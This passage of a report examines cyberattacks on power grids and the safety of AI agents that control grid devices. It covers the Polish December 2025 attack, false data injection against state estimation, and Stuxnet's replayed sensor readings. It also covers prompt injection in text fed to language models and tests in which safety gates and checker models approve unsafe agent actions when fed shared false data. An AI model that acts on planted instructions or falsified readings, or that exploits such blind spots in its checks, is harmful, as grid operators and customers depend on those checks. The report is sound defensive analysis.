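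Most of the public evidence comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, covers the farms, the manufacturer and the larger heat plant. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August, describes the smaller heat plant.

### What the operators lost and what they kept

The electricity from a large wind or solar farm passes through a substation, which raises its voltage and feeds it into the distribution grid. Usually nobody works there. The distribution utility reads measurements from the substation and sends commands to it through a remote terminal unit, a small computer that links the substation's equipment to the utility's SCADA system. The attackers made these units unusable, so the utilities could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely.

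The attackers also disabled other communication devices and erased some of the computers that display substation status. In two cases they shut down protection relays and prevented them from restarting. That was arguably worse than losing the remote connection, because a relay isolates equipment when a fault occurs. Power generation continued throughout. Phil Tonkin of the security company Dragos told SecurityWeek that there was now a way to repair terminal units, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field (*ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*).

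The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network between March and July and stole information about its operations. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people returned in December. On 29 December, the attackers tried to erase data across the plant's internal network, but security software blocked them. ESET, which makes the software, found three versions of the erasing program from that day. The attackers apparently made each new version because the previous one had failed.

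At the manufacturer, the attackers used a different erasing script, which CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. The script did not contribute to the damage to the farms.

The smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, is the most instructive case because the attackers gave commands there. At around seven in the morning, they stopped industrial controllers and locked the staff out of them. The steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped. Staff began to recover the plant at about 7:30, while the intruders stayed in the network until around 10:10. The staff kept the outage short by resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

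Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had also erased their logs. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one device elsewhere ran older software that kept its log through a reset. Poland's prime minister had spoken of two heat and power plants in January (The Hacker News, 2026), but the public had a detailed account of only one until August.

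### Why the farms kept generating

A wind turbine or solar inverter controls itself using its own measurements of wind, voltage and frequency. Operators use the remote connection to collect readings and occasionally to change settings, for example to cut output when a line is close to its limit. When the connection fails, most industrial devices stay in their last known state, according to SecurityWeek. The German turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 kept running for much the same reason.

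Keeping a farm in its last known state is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. Suppose a farm is at full output when it loses contact, and an hour later the wind has risen across the region and a nearby line is overloading. The utility can't reduce the farm's output remotely, so it has to disconnect the farm from the grid side or send a technician, which on 29 December would have meant travelling through a snowstorm. Polish utilities apparently didn't need to do either that day on a scale that affected the grid.

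### What commands could have done

Only the attackers know whether they also tried to operate the farms' equipment. Dragos, which helped one of the victims, found too few logs to tell, according to Kim Zetter's article *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* in Zero Day. The analysts' judgements that follow are therefore about something that did not happen.

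They start from different estimates of how much power was at stake. A common figure, 1.2 gigawatts or 5% of the Polish total, deserves caution. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) took it from a news article about Dragos' findings, and SecurityBuzz's *Poland Grid Hack Signals Shift in Cyberwarfare Strategy* repeats the 1.2 gigawatts. Neither CERT Polska's chapter on the farms nor the web summary of Dragos' brief, *ELECTRUM*, contains it. ThaiCERT gives the 5% as a share of power output, not of capacity. This is more plausible, since 1.2 is 5% of 24 gigawatts, close to what Poland uses on a winter day, while its installed capacity is more than twice as large. The 1.2 gigawatts seems to include both heat and power plants and farms.

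CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid under the conditions at the time. Dragos was more worried, according to Zero Day. It held that a sudden, simultaneous loss would have noticeably shifted the grid's frequency and could have caused cascading failures, though it thought the likely result was local outages rather than a national one.

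CERT Polska's judgement looks better supported for that day. Poland is part of the continental European grid, whose operators keep fast-acting reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, well over twice the highest figure reported for the attack. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which Dragos cites as a warning, is a weak precedent for a shortage of generation because excessive voltage was the main factor in that collapse.

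Other grids may be less able to withstand such an attack. Josh Hanrahan of Dragos said in Cyber Daily's *It could happen here* (2026) that a similar attack might go differently in Australia. Renewables supplied 51% of the energy in Australia's main electricity market in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about a quarter of generation in Poland, and Australia has less and less coal power to fall back on.

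Some politicians described the danger in stronger terms. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, and a Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk. The 500,000 figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant, where the attackers were trying to destroy data. CERT Polska's findings don't show how destroying that data would have cut off electricity to half a million people, although a plant that loses its computers in midwinter could have trouble keeping homes warm.

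The smaller heat plant is the only site where the effect of commands is known. A few commands stopped a turbine there, and people already in the building kept the outage short. Nobody was on site at the farms' substations. If the attackers had switched off 30 farms and then destroyed the remote terminal units, someone would have had to drive to each farm to restart it. Even an outage too small to threaten the grid could therefore have lasted a long time.

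Dragos thinks the attack on the farms was rushed and opportunistic, and that this limited the harm. It points out that destroying equipment is easier than operating it, which takes preparation for each site. CERT Polska's evidence partly supports this: the destruction inside individual substations appears to have been at least partly automated, which would hardly have worked if each device had needed its own plan. But not all of the campaign was rushed. The attackers had changed settings on some farms' computers three weeks earlier, and they spent 11 days in the smaller heat plant's network before they struck. Dragos made its assessment in January, before CERT Polska had disclosed what happened at that plant.

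### Who carried it out?

Everyone who has investigated the attack suspects Russia. The dispute is over which of its intelligence services was responsible.

On 23 January, ESET (2026) became the first to name a group. It attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the unit of Russian military intelligence behind the Ukrainian blackouts, because the erasing software and the attackers' methods resembled Sandworm's earlier work. A week later, ESET limited the claim to the data-erasing part of the attack. It had not seen how the attackers got in, and it thought another group might have done the preparation and then handed over to Sandworm, as ESET had observed in Ukraine. ESET also noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its operations in Poland or disguised them as ordinary crime, which gave a reason to doubt the attribution. Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence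 to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska instead attributed the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, because the servers and other devices the attackers had worked through largely matched those used by that group. The FBI has linked the group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to The Star's *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (2026). If CERT Polska is right, this is the first destructive attack publicly attributed to the group. CERT Polska saw some similarity between the erasing software and Sandworm's, but too little to count as evidence, and it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

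The investigators disagree partly because they saw different evidence. ESET had the erasing software, which its own product had caught. Dragos worked on a single victim's case. CERT Polska compared evidence from many victims and traced the connections between them, which gives its conclusion more weight for the campaign as a whole. A division of work between two groups would explain both sets of evidence, but CERT Polska holds that one actor carried out all the attacks it described in January.

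On 13 July 2026, governments backed CERT Polska's attribution. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blames the FSB's 16th Centre for sabotage in Poland, including against heat and power plants, and the UK government named the same unit. According to Holyrood, Britain treats the unit and Static Tundra as the same. Poland endorsed the European position in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). None of these statements offers technical evidence about the Polish case, though the governments may have intelligence that they can't publish. Russia denies carrying out such attacks, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

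The FSB is therefore the most likely culprit, and it is still unclear whether Sandworm helped. CERT Polska has not formally attributed the attack on the smaller heat plant, but the same group was very likely responsible. The intruders reached the plant from one of the wind farms they had already entered, and they disabled some of its equipment in the same way as at the farms.

### Thirty farms with the same set-up

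If the 1.2 gigawatts is roughly right, the average site had a capacity of about 40 megawatts, a loss any grid operator could quickly cover. Together, the sites had the capacity of a large power station, which would have guards and its own security staff. Dragos observes that small sites have tighter budgets, depend heavily on remote access, and often fall below the size at which security rules apply.

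Owners and installers like to give every site the same equipment and settings because this makes the sites cheaper to build and maintain. But an attacker who has worked out how to enter one site can then enter the others with little extra work. Zero Day quotes Dragos as saying that "a single exploit becomes a system-wide compromise". In the Polish attack, some farms had set up their display computers differently from the others, and CERT Polska found that the attackers failed to get into those machines and left them undamaged.

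Spreading generation over many sites offers some protection, since an attacker has to hit more of them to have the same effect. But it helps much less when the sites are identical.

If Dragos is right, the attackers in Poland went no further than destroying devices partly because each farm needed different commands. An agent that coordinates such sites would remove that difficulty, because it takes one instruction, such as "reduce output by 200 megawatts", and works out the right command for every site. Anyone who controls the agent could give harmful orders to all of the sites without knowing how any of them works, and the agent could also give such orders by mistake.

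One precaution is to limit how much a coordinator can change at once. Software outside the agent could release a new setting to three of 30 farms, wait for their measurements, and only then release it to the next group. This takes time, but planning and most dispatch are slow enough to allow it. Each farm should also keep its own limits that no remote order can override.

The intruders reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm with which it had no dealings. Both sites used the same network to communicate with the grid operator, and the industry had treated that network as secure. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust it no more than the public internet and to allow only the traffic that a defined task requires. A platform through which an agent reaches thousands of batteries would be a similar shared network, and it would need the same restrictions to keep an intruder in one house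 from reaching the others.

### What should happen when contact is lost?

The Polish farms withstood the attack because they could keep working without instructions. When an agent controls a group of devices, designers have to decide in advance what each device does if instructions stop arriving, and no choice is safe in every situation.

| What the device does when it loses contact | Advantage | Danger |
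|---|---|---|
| Keeps its last setting | Supply continues through a short interruption | The setting may become wrong as conditions change |
| Keeps its last setting until a fixed time, then returns to a default | Old orders can't persist indefinitely | Thousands of devices may change at the same moment |
| Stops at once | No device runs unsupervised | Cutting communications is enough to cause a loss of power |

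Stopping when communication is lost is often the cautious choice for a machine that could injure someone. In Poland, however, it would have halted generation at 30 farms without the attackers having to send any operating commands. The second rule is usually best for batteries and car chargers, provided the local wires can tolerate the default.

Suppose the aggregator in the earlier example, whose 10,000 home batteries are supplying 50 megawatts until nine, loses contact with 3,000 of them at half past seven. Because the order has an end time, those batteries keep supplying their 15 megawatts and stop at nine. If they all stop in the same second, the grid loses 15 megawatts at once. If each stops at a random moment in the ten minutes after nine, supply falls by about 1.5 megawatts a minute, which other generators can easily make up.

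In the meantime, the coordinator lacks information about what the 3,000 batteries are doing. If only communications have failed, they are still delivering 15 megawatts. If the batteries themselves have failed, they are delivering nothing. If an attacker has ordered them to charge, they may be drawing 15 megawatts, so their true output could be anywhere from plus 15 to minus 15 megawatts. If the coordinator treats them as stopped and orders other batteries to make up the difference, it may push 15 megawatts too many into the grid. If it treats them as still working normally, it may leave the operator 30 megawatts short.

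The coordinator should therefore report the range rather than a single guess, and leave the missing batteries out of any new promise. The distribution utility's substation meters can narrow the range because they don't depend on the aggregator's connection. Until they do, the coordinator should avoid large corrections.

A language model needs particular help with missing readings because it can easily proceed as if nothing were missing. Without software to check its figures, the model that Mylonas and colleagues tested often gave numbers that the data did not support. Ordinary software should timestamp every measurement, mark old ones as unknown, and block new commands to any device that has stopped reporting. It should also prevent the agent from repeatedly sending the same command. Repeated repair attempts are harmless in a simulator, but on a real network the commands may queue up and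 take effect together when the connection returns.

An agent should also avoid settling on a cause too early. At the smaller heat plant, a contractor's mistake was a reasonable explanation, and an agent that had read the maintenance schedule would probably have reached it too. Knowledge of events at other sites showed that it was wrong. CERT Polska concludes that operators should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, and an agent can follow that advice by passing on the facts and labelling the cause as unknown.

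Restoring contact with devices may take a long time. The attackers in Poland changed settings to slow repairs, and some equipment needed replacing. A default that works for an evening may not work for several weeks, because the weather changes and a battery's owner still wants to use it. Devices should therefore be able to run on local rules indefinitely, including when the coordinator fails.

An attacker may have altered a device's settings while it was out of reach, so when it reappears, the utility or aggregator should compare its program and settings with an approved copy before giving it orders again. That copy should be stored where the agent can't change it. If the device needs a reset, someone should save its logs first. The heat plant's staff were right to put speed ahead of preserving evidence on a freezing morning, but an automated recovery process could copy the logs to another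 machine in the time it takes to load the backup.

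## What happens when a grid operator is given false measurements?

The attackers in Poland stopped the readings from wind and solar farms, which is easier to notice than false readings that keep arriving. Control rooms have long had a statistical check for wrong readings, but engineers designed it to catch broken meters, and since 2009 researchers have studied how well it detects deliberately falsified readings. An agent in a control room would depend on this check too, since it would usually get its information about the grid from the software that runs it.

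### From readings to a picture of the grid

State estimation combines a limited number of imperfect readings into a single picture of the grid. In a real grid, the unknowns are the voltages at every node, from which software can calculate all the power flows. A much smaller example is enough to show how the method works.

A substation supplies two feeders, the lines that carry power out to neighbourhoods. The first carries 40 megawatts and the second 60. Each has a meter, and a third meter at the substation measures the total, 100. (Losses are ignored here.) The software then goes through five steps:

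1. It collects the readings in a list, z = (40, 60, 100).
2. It uses a grid model, H, to work out what each meter should read in any given state. If the two flows are x₁ and x₂, the meters should read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Real meters are slightly off, so z = Hx + e, where e stands for their errors.
3. It finds the best-fitting state, x̂, the pair of flows whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones.
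4. It subtracts the predicted readings from the measured ones. The differences, r = z − Hx̂, are the residuals.
5. It divides each residual by the typical error σ of that meter, squares the results and adds them up:

J = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + (r₃/σ₃)²

The "closest" state in step 3 is the one that makes J as small as possible, so an accurate meter counts for more than a poor one. If even this smallest J is above a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. This test is called bad-data detection.

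With the correct readings, the measurements agree exactly and J is zero. Now suppose the first feeder's meter breaks and reads 55 megawatts instead of 40. The feeders appear to carry 115 megawatts while the substation meter reads 100, a mismatch of 15. If each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt, the best fit spreads the mismatch evenly across the three meters, with estimated flows of 50 and 55 and a total of 105. The residuals are 5, 5 and −5, and J is 75. With three readings and two unknowns, ordinary errors push J above 6.6 only one time in a hundred, so the software raises an alarm.

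The operator can't tell from the alarm which meter is broken, because all three residuals are the same size. The estimate for the second feeder is also off by 5 megawatts, although its meter works correctly. The method depends on spare measurements, and adding a fourth meter solves both problems. If this meter is a second one on the first feeder and reads 40, the residuals become 9 for the broken meter and 6, 3 and 3 for the others, in absolute value. The software discards the reading that fits worst and repeats the calculation, and the remaining three readings agree exactly.

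Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through. An estimator that runs every five minutes, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false alarm on each run, will raise about three false alarms a day.

### Wrong readings that agree

Suppose instead that a technician has entered the same wrong scaling factor for all three meters, so that each reads 10% high. The readings are 44, 66 and 110. They add up, so every residual is zero and the test passes, even though the estimate is 10 megawatts too high. The test misses the error because it compares the readings only with each other and with the grid model, not with the actual power in the wires.

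Engineers already had some methods for detecting several bad readings that interact. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker could deliberately defeat these methods through false data injection, which means changing the measurements a controller relies on. They proved that an attacker who knew the grid's configuration and controlled suitable meters could shift parts of the estimate by any amount without increasing the residuals. All existing detection methods for the simplified grid model they studied were vulnerable, because they all relied on bad readings producing large residuals.

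A longer version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), reports simulations on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 nodes. The largest had 1,122 meters, and controlling ten of them was enough in most cases to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value. An attacker without the right meters for a perfectly consistent falsification could still distort the estimate somewhat and stay under the threshold, because it allows for ordinary meter error.

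An operator uses the estimate to predict what would happen if a line or power station failed, and to decide which generators should run. A wrong estimate can therefore hide an overload or show one that doesn't exist. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a second danger, which arises even when the operator detects the falsification. Once the software has discarded the suspect readings, too few may remain to estimate the state of the affected part of the grid. The operator then cannot see a fault there until its effects reach an area with enough trustworthy meters.

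### How much would an attacker need?

Liu and colleagues were cautious about how much of a threat the attack posed in practice. The attacker they describe needs the current layout of the grid, including which lines are in service. This layout changes with every repair and unexpected outage, and normally only the control centre has it. The attacker also has to alter meter readings, either at the meters, which are mostly in protected substations, or before the estimator uses them. Even then, an experienced operator might notice something odd.

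The proof also concerns a simplified model. Engineers often use a DC model, which treats the relation between voltages and flows as a straight line to make calculation faster, while the full AC model uses the true, curved relation. El Mrabet and Ranganathan note that false measurements calculated with the DC model tend to cause mismatches in the AC model and so trigger the alarm. An attacker who knew the operator's own estimate could avoid this, but they consider that estimate difficult to obtain in practice. They also cite work on attacks that need only imperfect knowledge of the grid, or almost none, so in theory an attacker needs less knowledge than it seemed in 2009. For a well-metered transmission grid, the original assumptions still seem hard to meet.

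The local distribution grid, where most DERs are connected, is more exposed. Utilities have few meters there, so they fill the gaps with forecasts of what customers are using. Suppose the utility in the earlier example has a forecast of 100 megawatts, with a typical error of 30, instead of a substation meter. The broken meter again reads 55. The mismatch is still 15, but that is well within the forecast's usual error, so J falls from 75 to about 0.25. No alarm goes off, and the estimator accepts the wrong reading almost unchanged.

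*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found the same effect in a simulated feeder with 26 solar installations, where forecasts of customers' demand were typically off by 30%. For the median installation, only about 1% of an error in its reported power showed up in that reading's own residual, because there was little other data to check the reading against. A fault or an intruder in one vendor's cloud could also change many of these readings together.

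The grid model can be wrong too, because distribution records often contain mistakes, such as listing a house on the wrong one of a line's three phases. In Xia's simulations, bad-data tests caught large errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but missed small ones, such as a single wrong phase.

Such errors matter when an agent asks to lift a cap on solar exports. If the estimated voltage is lower than the real one, an unsafe change looks safe. In Xia's tests, safety gates that relied on the same false data approved most such requests.

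### Has it happened?

No confirmed attack on a grid's state estimator has been made public. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE, treats false data as a main threat to the grid, but the real incidents it lists are of other kinds, including the Ukrainian blackouts, ransomware, and weaknesses found in solar inverters. The list isn't fully reliable, because it associates the Polish attack with an outage for about half a million people that did not happen.

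The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020) covers attacks that leave operators without readings, including the one in Poland. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers attacks that give operators false information, and lists only two examples, Stuxnet and the malware used in the Kyiv attack of 2016, Industroyer. Industroyer could mislead operators about the status of protective relays, but neither example involved a state estimator.

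This absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Perfectly consistent false measurements would set off no alarm, so a utility would discover them only through some other source, and might then keep the discovery quiet. But attackers have also had little reason to falsify measurements. The intruders in Ukraine could open circuit breakers directly, and anyone with that access doesn't need to trick the operator into opening them.

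Estimators have also failed without an attacker. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada with a population of about 50 million. For most of that afternoon MISO, which was responsible for monitoring the area where the blackout began, had no working state estimate. At first, the estimator failed because MISO's grid model showed a line in service that had gone out. The readings were correct, but they differed from the model so much that the software couldn't find a good solution. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on. The case gives an idea of what operators lose when they can't rely on the estimate.

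False displays are already a problem. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which several American agencies issued in April and updated in July, warns that attackers had manipulated the data on operators' screens. The affected sectors included water, energy and local government. According to CISA, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses "in a few cases". CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that the number of victims was unconfirmed. Changing a display is simpler than deceiving a state estimator, because the false values don't have to be consistent with readings from the rest of the grid.

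### What Stuxnet's operators saw

The best-documented case of operators seeing false readings comes from the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. *To kill a centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system security consultancy Langner Group, reconstructs two versions of the malware from its code.

The earlier version, which someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. The false values went to the control-room screens and to any software meant to raise an alarm.

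The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and suspended the plant's own control program while it worked. Many accounts state that this version, too, replayed recordings, which the Langner Group calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The suspended program stopped updating the values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have continued to show the last normal speed. Since the speed is constant in normal operation, a frozen number looked right. A stale value can therefore mislead an agent as much as a forged one, and nobody can recognise it from the number alone.

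The staff did have one independent source of information, the noise of the centrifuges. In one sequence, the malware slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. According to the Langner Group, anyone in the hall could have heard this without ear protection.

The amount of damage Stuxnet did is less certain than its reputation suggests. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, at rates of up to 10% a year, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Langner Group adds that there is no information on how many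 controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. It estimates that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme by two years. There is much stronger evidence that the malware contained a function for feeding false readings to operators, because analysts could read it in the code.

### What can an operator do about it?

One defence is to protect enough meters that any false reading will contradict a true one. In the three-meter example, two are enough. If nobody can alter the readings from the second feeder and the substation, the operator can use them to calculate both feeder flows, and a false reading from the first feeder will cause a mismatch. In general, the operator must be able to calculate every unknown from the protected meters alone. For the 300-node test grid in the simplified model, that means protecting about 300 of the 1,122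 meters. A distribution utility may not have that many meters to protect.

Protection against false measurements usually includes digital signatures. MITRE ATT&CK recommends these, along with a separate channel for checking data. A signature confirms which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. At Natanz, the false values came from the plant's own controllers, so their signatures would have been genuine.

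Independent measurements help with this problem. Transmission operators increasingly have phasor measurement units, which record voltage and its phase angle 30 to 60 times a second and timestamp each reading using satellite signals. El Mrabet and Ranganathan count more than 2,500 in North America. For distribution grids, Xia proposes using voltage readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the utility by a different path from solar inverters' reports.

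To be independent, the two sources must not share anything that could make both wrong. Phasor units in different places, from different manufacturers, still rely on the same satellites for the time, and El Mrabet and Ranganathan cite an experiment in which a timing error of a few microseconds took a unit outside its permitted error. An error in the shared time would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail. Similarly, two reports that pass through one vendor's cloud are closer to one measurement than to two.

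Physical plausibility checks compare a reading with what the equipment can do. A solar panel can't generate at midnight. If a home battery reports an output of 5 kilowatts for an hour, its charge should fall by at least 5 kilowatt-hours. Real measurements also fluctuate a little, so pressure readings that repeat exactly every 21 seconds should trigger an alarm. Ordinary software can easily run these checks before an agent receives the data, but they catch careless falsifications better than careful ones. For instance, the same inverter reports both the battery's output and its charge, so someone who controls the inverter can make the two readings match.

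A more active method is moving target defence, in which the operator changes some electrical properties of the lines at unpredictable times, so that a falsification based on the old properties no longer fits. The task force report calls this method most attractive against slow, stealthy attacks, but the method has an operating cost. Zografopoulos and colleagues also discuss machine learning detectors, which can find patterns that the residual test misses. Attackers can deceive these detectors too, and they may fail when conditions differ from their training data. Detectors of any kind that have passed only idealised simulations often fail under real noise, delays and protection equipment, which is a good reason to discount high detection rates from papers that tested only on simulated data.

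An agent can use any of a utility's defences only if it receives more than the final estimate. It also needs timestamps, the residuals, and a label that distinguishes measurements from forecasts. An estimate of 54.98 megawatts looks equally precise whether it is based on three good meters or on one broken meter and a guess.

### Early tests on language models

The first research on false inputs to language models in the power sector used text rather than measurements. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) gave five models 423 short news messages and asked whether each described an incident at a renewable energy site. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all long superseded. They classified 89% to 94% of the original messages correctly, roughly matching or beating a purpose-built classifier.

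Li and colleagues then added three variants of misleading text to the messages, and accuracy fell to between 34% and 59%. With the variant meant to hide incidents, all five models missed every incident but still scored 52%, because 52% of the messages had nothing to do with an incident. An operator who watched only accuracy would have thought the tool was mediocre and not noticed that it had stopped detecting incidents.

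Li and colleagues call this bad data injection, but it differs from the attack on state estimation. The added text was a prompt injection, which is text in a model's input data that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A false voltage reading contains no instruction, so a model that has learned to ignore every planted command could still act on the reading.

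## Can a safety check stop an agent that acts on false data?

A filter for planted commands can't catch a false reading, so many researchers check the agent's proposed action instead of the text it reads. The agent proposes a change, a digital twin of the grid predicts its effects, and a safety gate approves or refuses the change. But the twin usually relies on the same measurements and records as the agent, so a false reading that leads the agent to propose a harmful action can also lead the gate to approve it.

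### How a gate decides

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes such a gate for a transmission network. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to pass through the gate. It can change a generator's output, open a line, cut some load or do nothing. For each proposal, the gate takes four steps:

1. It checks that the command is well formed, refers to real equipment and stays within the permitted numbers.
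2. It applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and calculates the resulting power flows with the simplified DC model.
3. It checks that the network would stay connected, that no line or generator would exceed its limit, and that the load cut would stay within a fixed budget.
4. It releases the command only if all these conditions hold. Otherwise nothing happens on the grid, and a person or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

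The twin uses the grid's estimated state x and the proposed action a to predict the resulting state f̂(x, a). The gate releases a well-formed command only if this predicted state is in S, the set of acceptable states. Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, provided that no command can bypass the gate and the twin's prediction is exactly right.

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated 14-node network, using proposals from a random generator rather than a language model. In 500 trials that represented attacks, the generator produced 421 unsafe commands. Checking the commands' format stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. The gate let none through and usually took less than half a millisecond per decision.

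As Rafy points out, the same model and data determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate released, so the perfect score confirms only that the program applies its own rule correctly. In a more informative test, the real grid differed from the twin. When the real load at each node differed from the measured load by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than the twin's, it approved 30.09%. It approved about 10% even when the twin's ratings were only 5% too high. Errors in the ratings let more unsafe actions through because they all went in the same direction, while errors in the loads partly cancelled out.

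Grid-Agent has a similar weakness, since its planner and validator use the same network model. The software layer that Mylonas and colleagues built flags missing or implausible values, but a plausible false measurement would pass. The layer also can't detect when the language model retrieves the wrong data. In 11 of 310 ordinary tasks, the language model made a mistake such as fetching figures for the wrong hour, or solar output instead of wind, even though every number in its answer could be traced to its source.

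### Why a second opinion may add little

One remedy is to have another model check the proposal. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside the power sector, on simulated software tasks such as restarting failed jobs and changing access rights. Two checks had to agree before an action could go ahead. The second check used either the same model as the first or a different one, and read either the same data source or an independent one. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that both checks approved.

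| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped far more than changing the model. The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date and the independent one was usually current. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when both read the shared source, but 7.3% when one read the independent source. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4%.

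The checkers were small models of about 4 billion parameters each, and they failed a further test on financial tables. One rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when given the correct table than when given a corrupted one. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. This limitation matters less for a gate on the grid, where ordinary software can compare a voltage with a limit.

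Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains the problem in terms of statistics. Another report is evidence only if it adds information about the truth that the earlier reports lack. In a simple statistical model, *m* equally accurate reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. If ρ is 0.7, ten reports are worth about 1.37 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth less than 1.43. Bara also had a language model produce reports on synthetic documents. When one report was available, the estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from the same evidence, a method that treated them as independent gave a much narrower range, which contained the true value only 26% of the time.

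The wording of reports generally doesn't show whether they come from independent measurements. One measurement may produce several reports that look different, and independent measurements may produce identical reports. A safety check therefore needs a record of where each piece of data came from.

### A test feeder where the true voltage is known

The most detailed test of shared data in a power grid is Xia's November 2026 study. It simulates a feeder with 123 buses, or network nodes, and 26 solar systems totaling 8.13 megawatts. One simulation stands in for the real feeder. The operator's digital twin is a separate model that receives only measurements, forecasts and records, so Xia can compare each decision with what would have happened on the feeder.

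Each case is a request to export more power from two to five solar systems that the operator has limited to at most a fifth of their available power. The voltage must not exceed 105% of its nominal value, and Xia set all 1,654 requests close to this limit. The safe requests would bring the highest voltage on the feeder to between 104% and 104.95%, and the unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%. This makes the test demanding, so a utility should not expect the same error rates on an ordinary day.

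The conventional gate in the study predicts voltages with the full AC model and runs bad-data detection. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. When Xia simulated an attacker who controlled the solar systems' reports through the vendor cloud, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Without the false data, it would have refused 99% of the same requests.

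Xia gives the attacker full knowledge of the operator's grid model and measurements, which would be hard to obtain in practice. An attacker who could falsify only the requesting aggregator's reports was less successful, getting 39% of the unsafe requests past the conventional gate. Honest data from other solar installations made the falsification easier to detect.

Asking the solar systems for their voltages again barely helped. The query went through the same compromised cloud and returned the same false values, so the gate still approved 94% of unsafe requests. Adding a safety margin makes the gate refuse any request predicted to come within a set distance of the limit. With a margin of 0.5%, the gate approved 71% of unsafe requests and refused 51% of safe ones. A margin of 1% reduced unsafe approvals to 22%, but the gate then refused every safe request. The operator loses safe exports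 every day, even without an attack, and an attacker who knows the margin can allow for it.

The margin blocked safe exports partly because the test placed every safe request within 1% of the limit. On a feeder with more room, a margin would block fewer safe exports, but the operator still couldn't use it to check whether the voltage estimate was right.

### Checking the result with independent meters

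Xia's alternative gate uses the voltage readings from customers' electricity meters as independent evidence. It first runs the conventional check. It then picks four metered points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise, and requires at each of them that

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit.

Suppose the nominal voltage is 120 volts, so the limit is 126. The true voltage at a house is 124.8 volts, and the requested export would raise it by 1.6 volts, to 126.4. False data have lowered the operator's estimate to 124.2 volts, so the conventional gate predicts 125.8 volts and approves the request. The new gate adds 1.6 volts to the meter's reading of 124.8, gets 126.4 and rejects the request.

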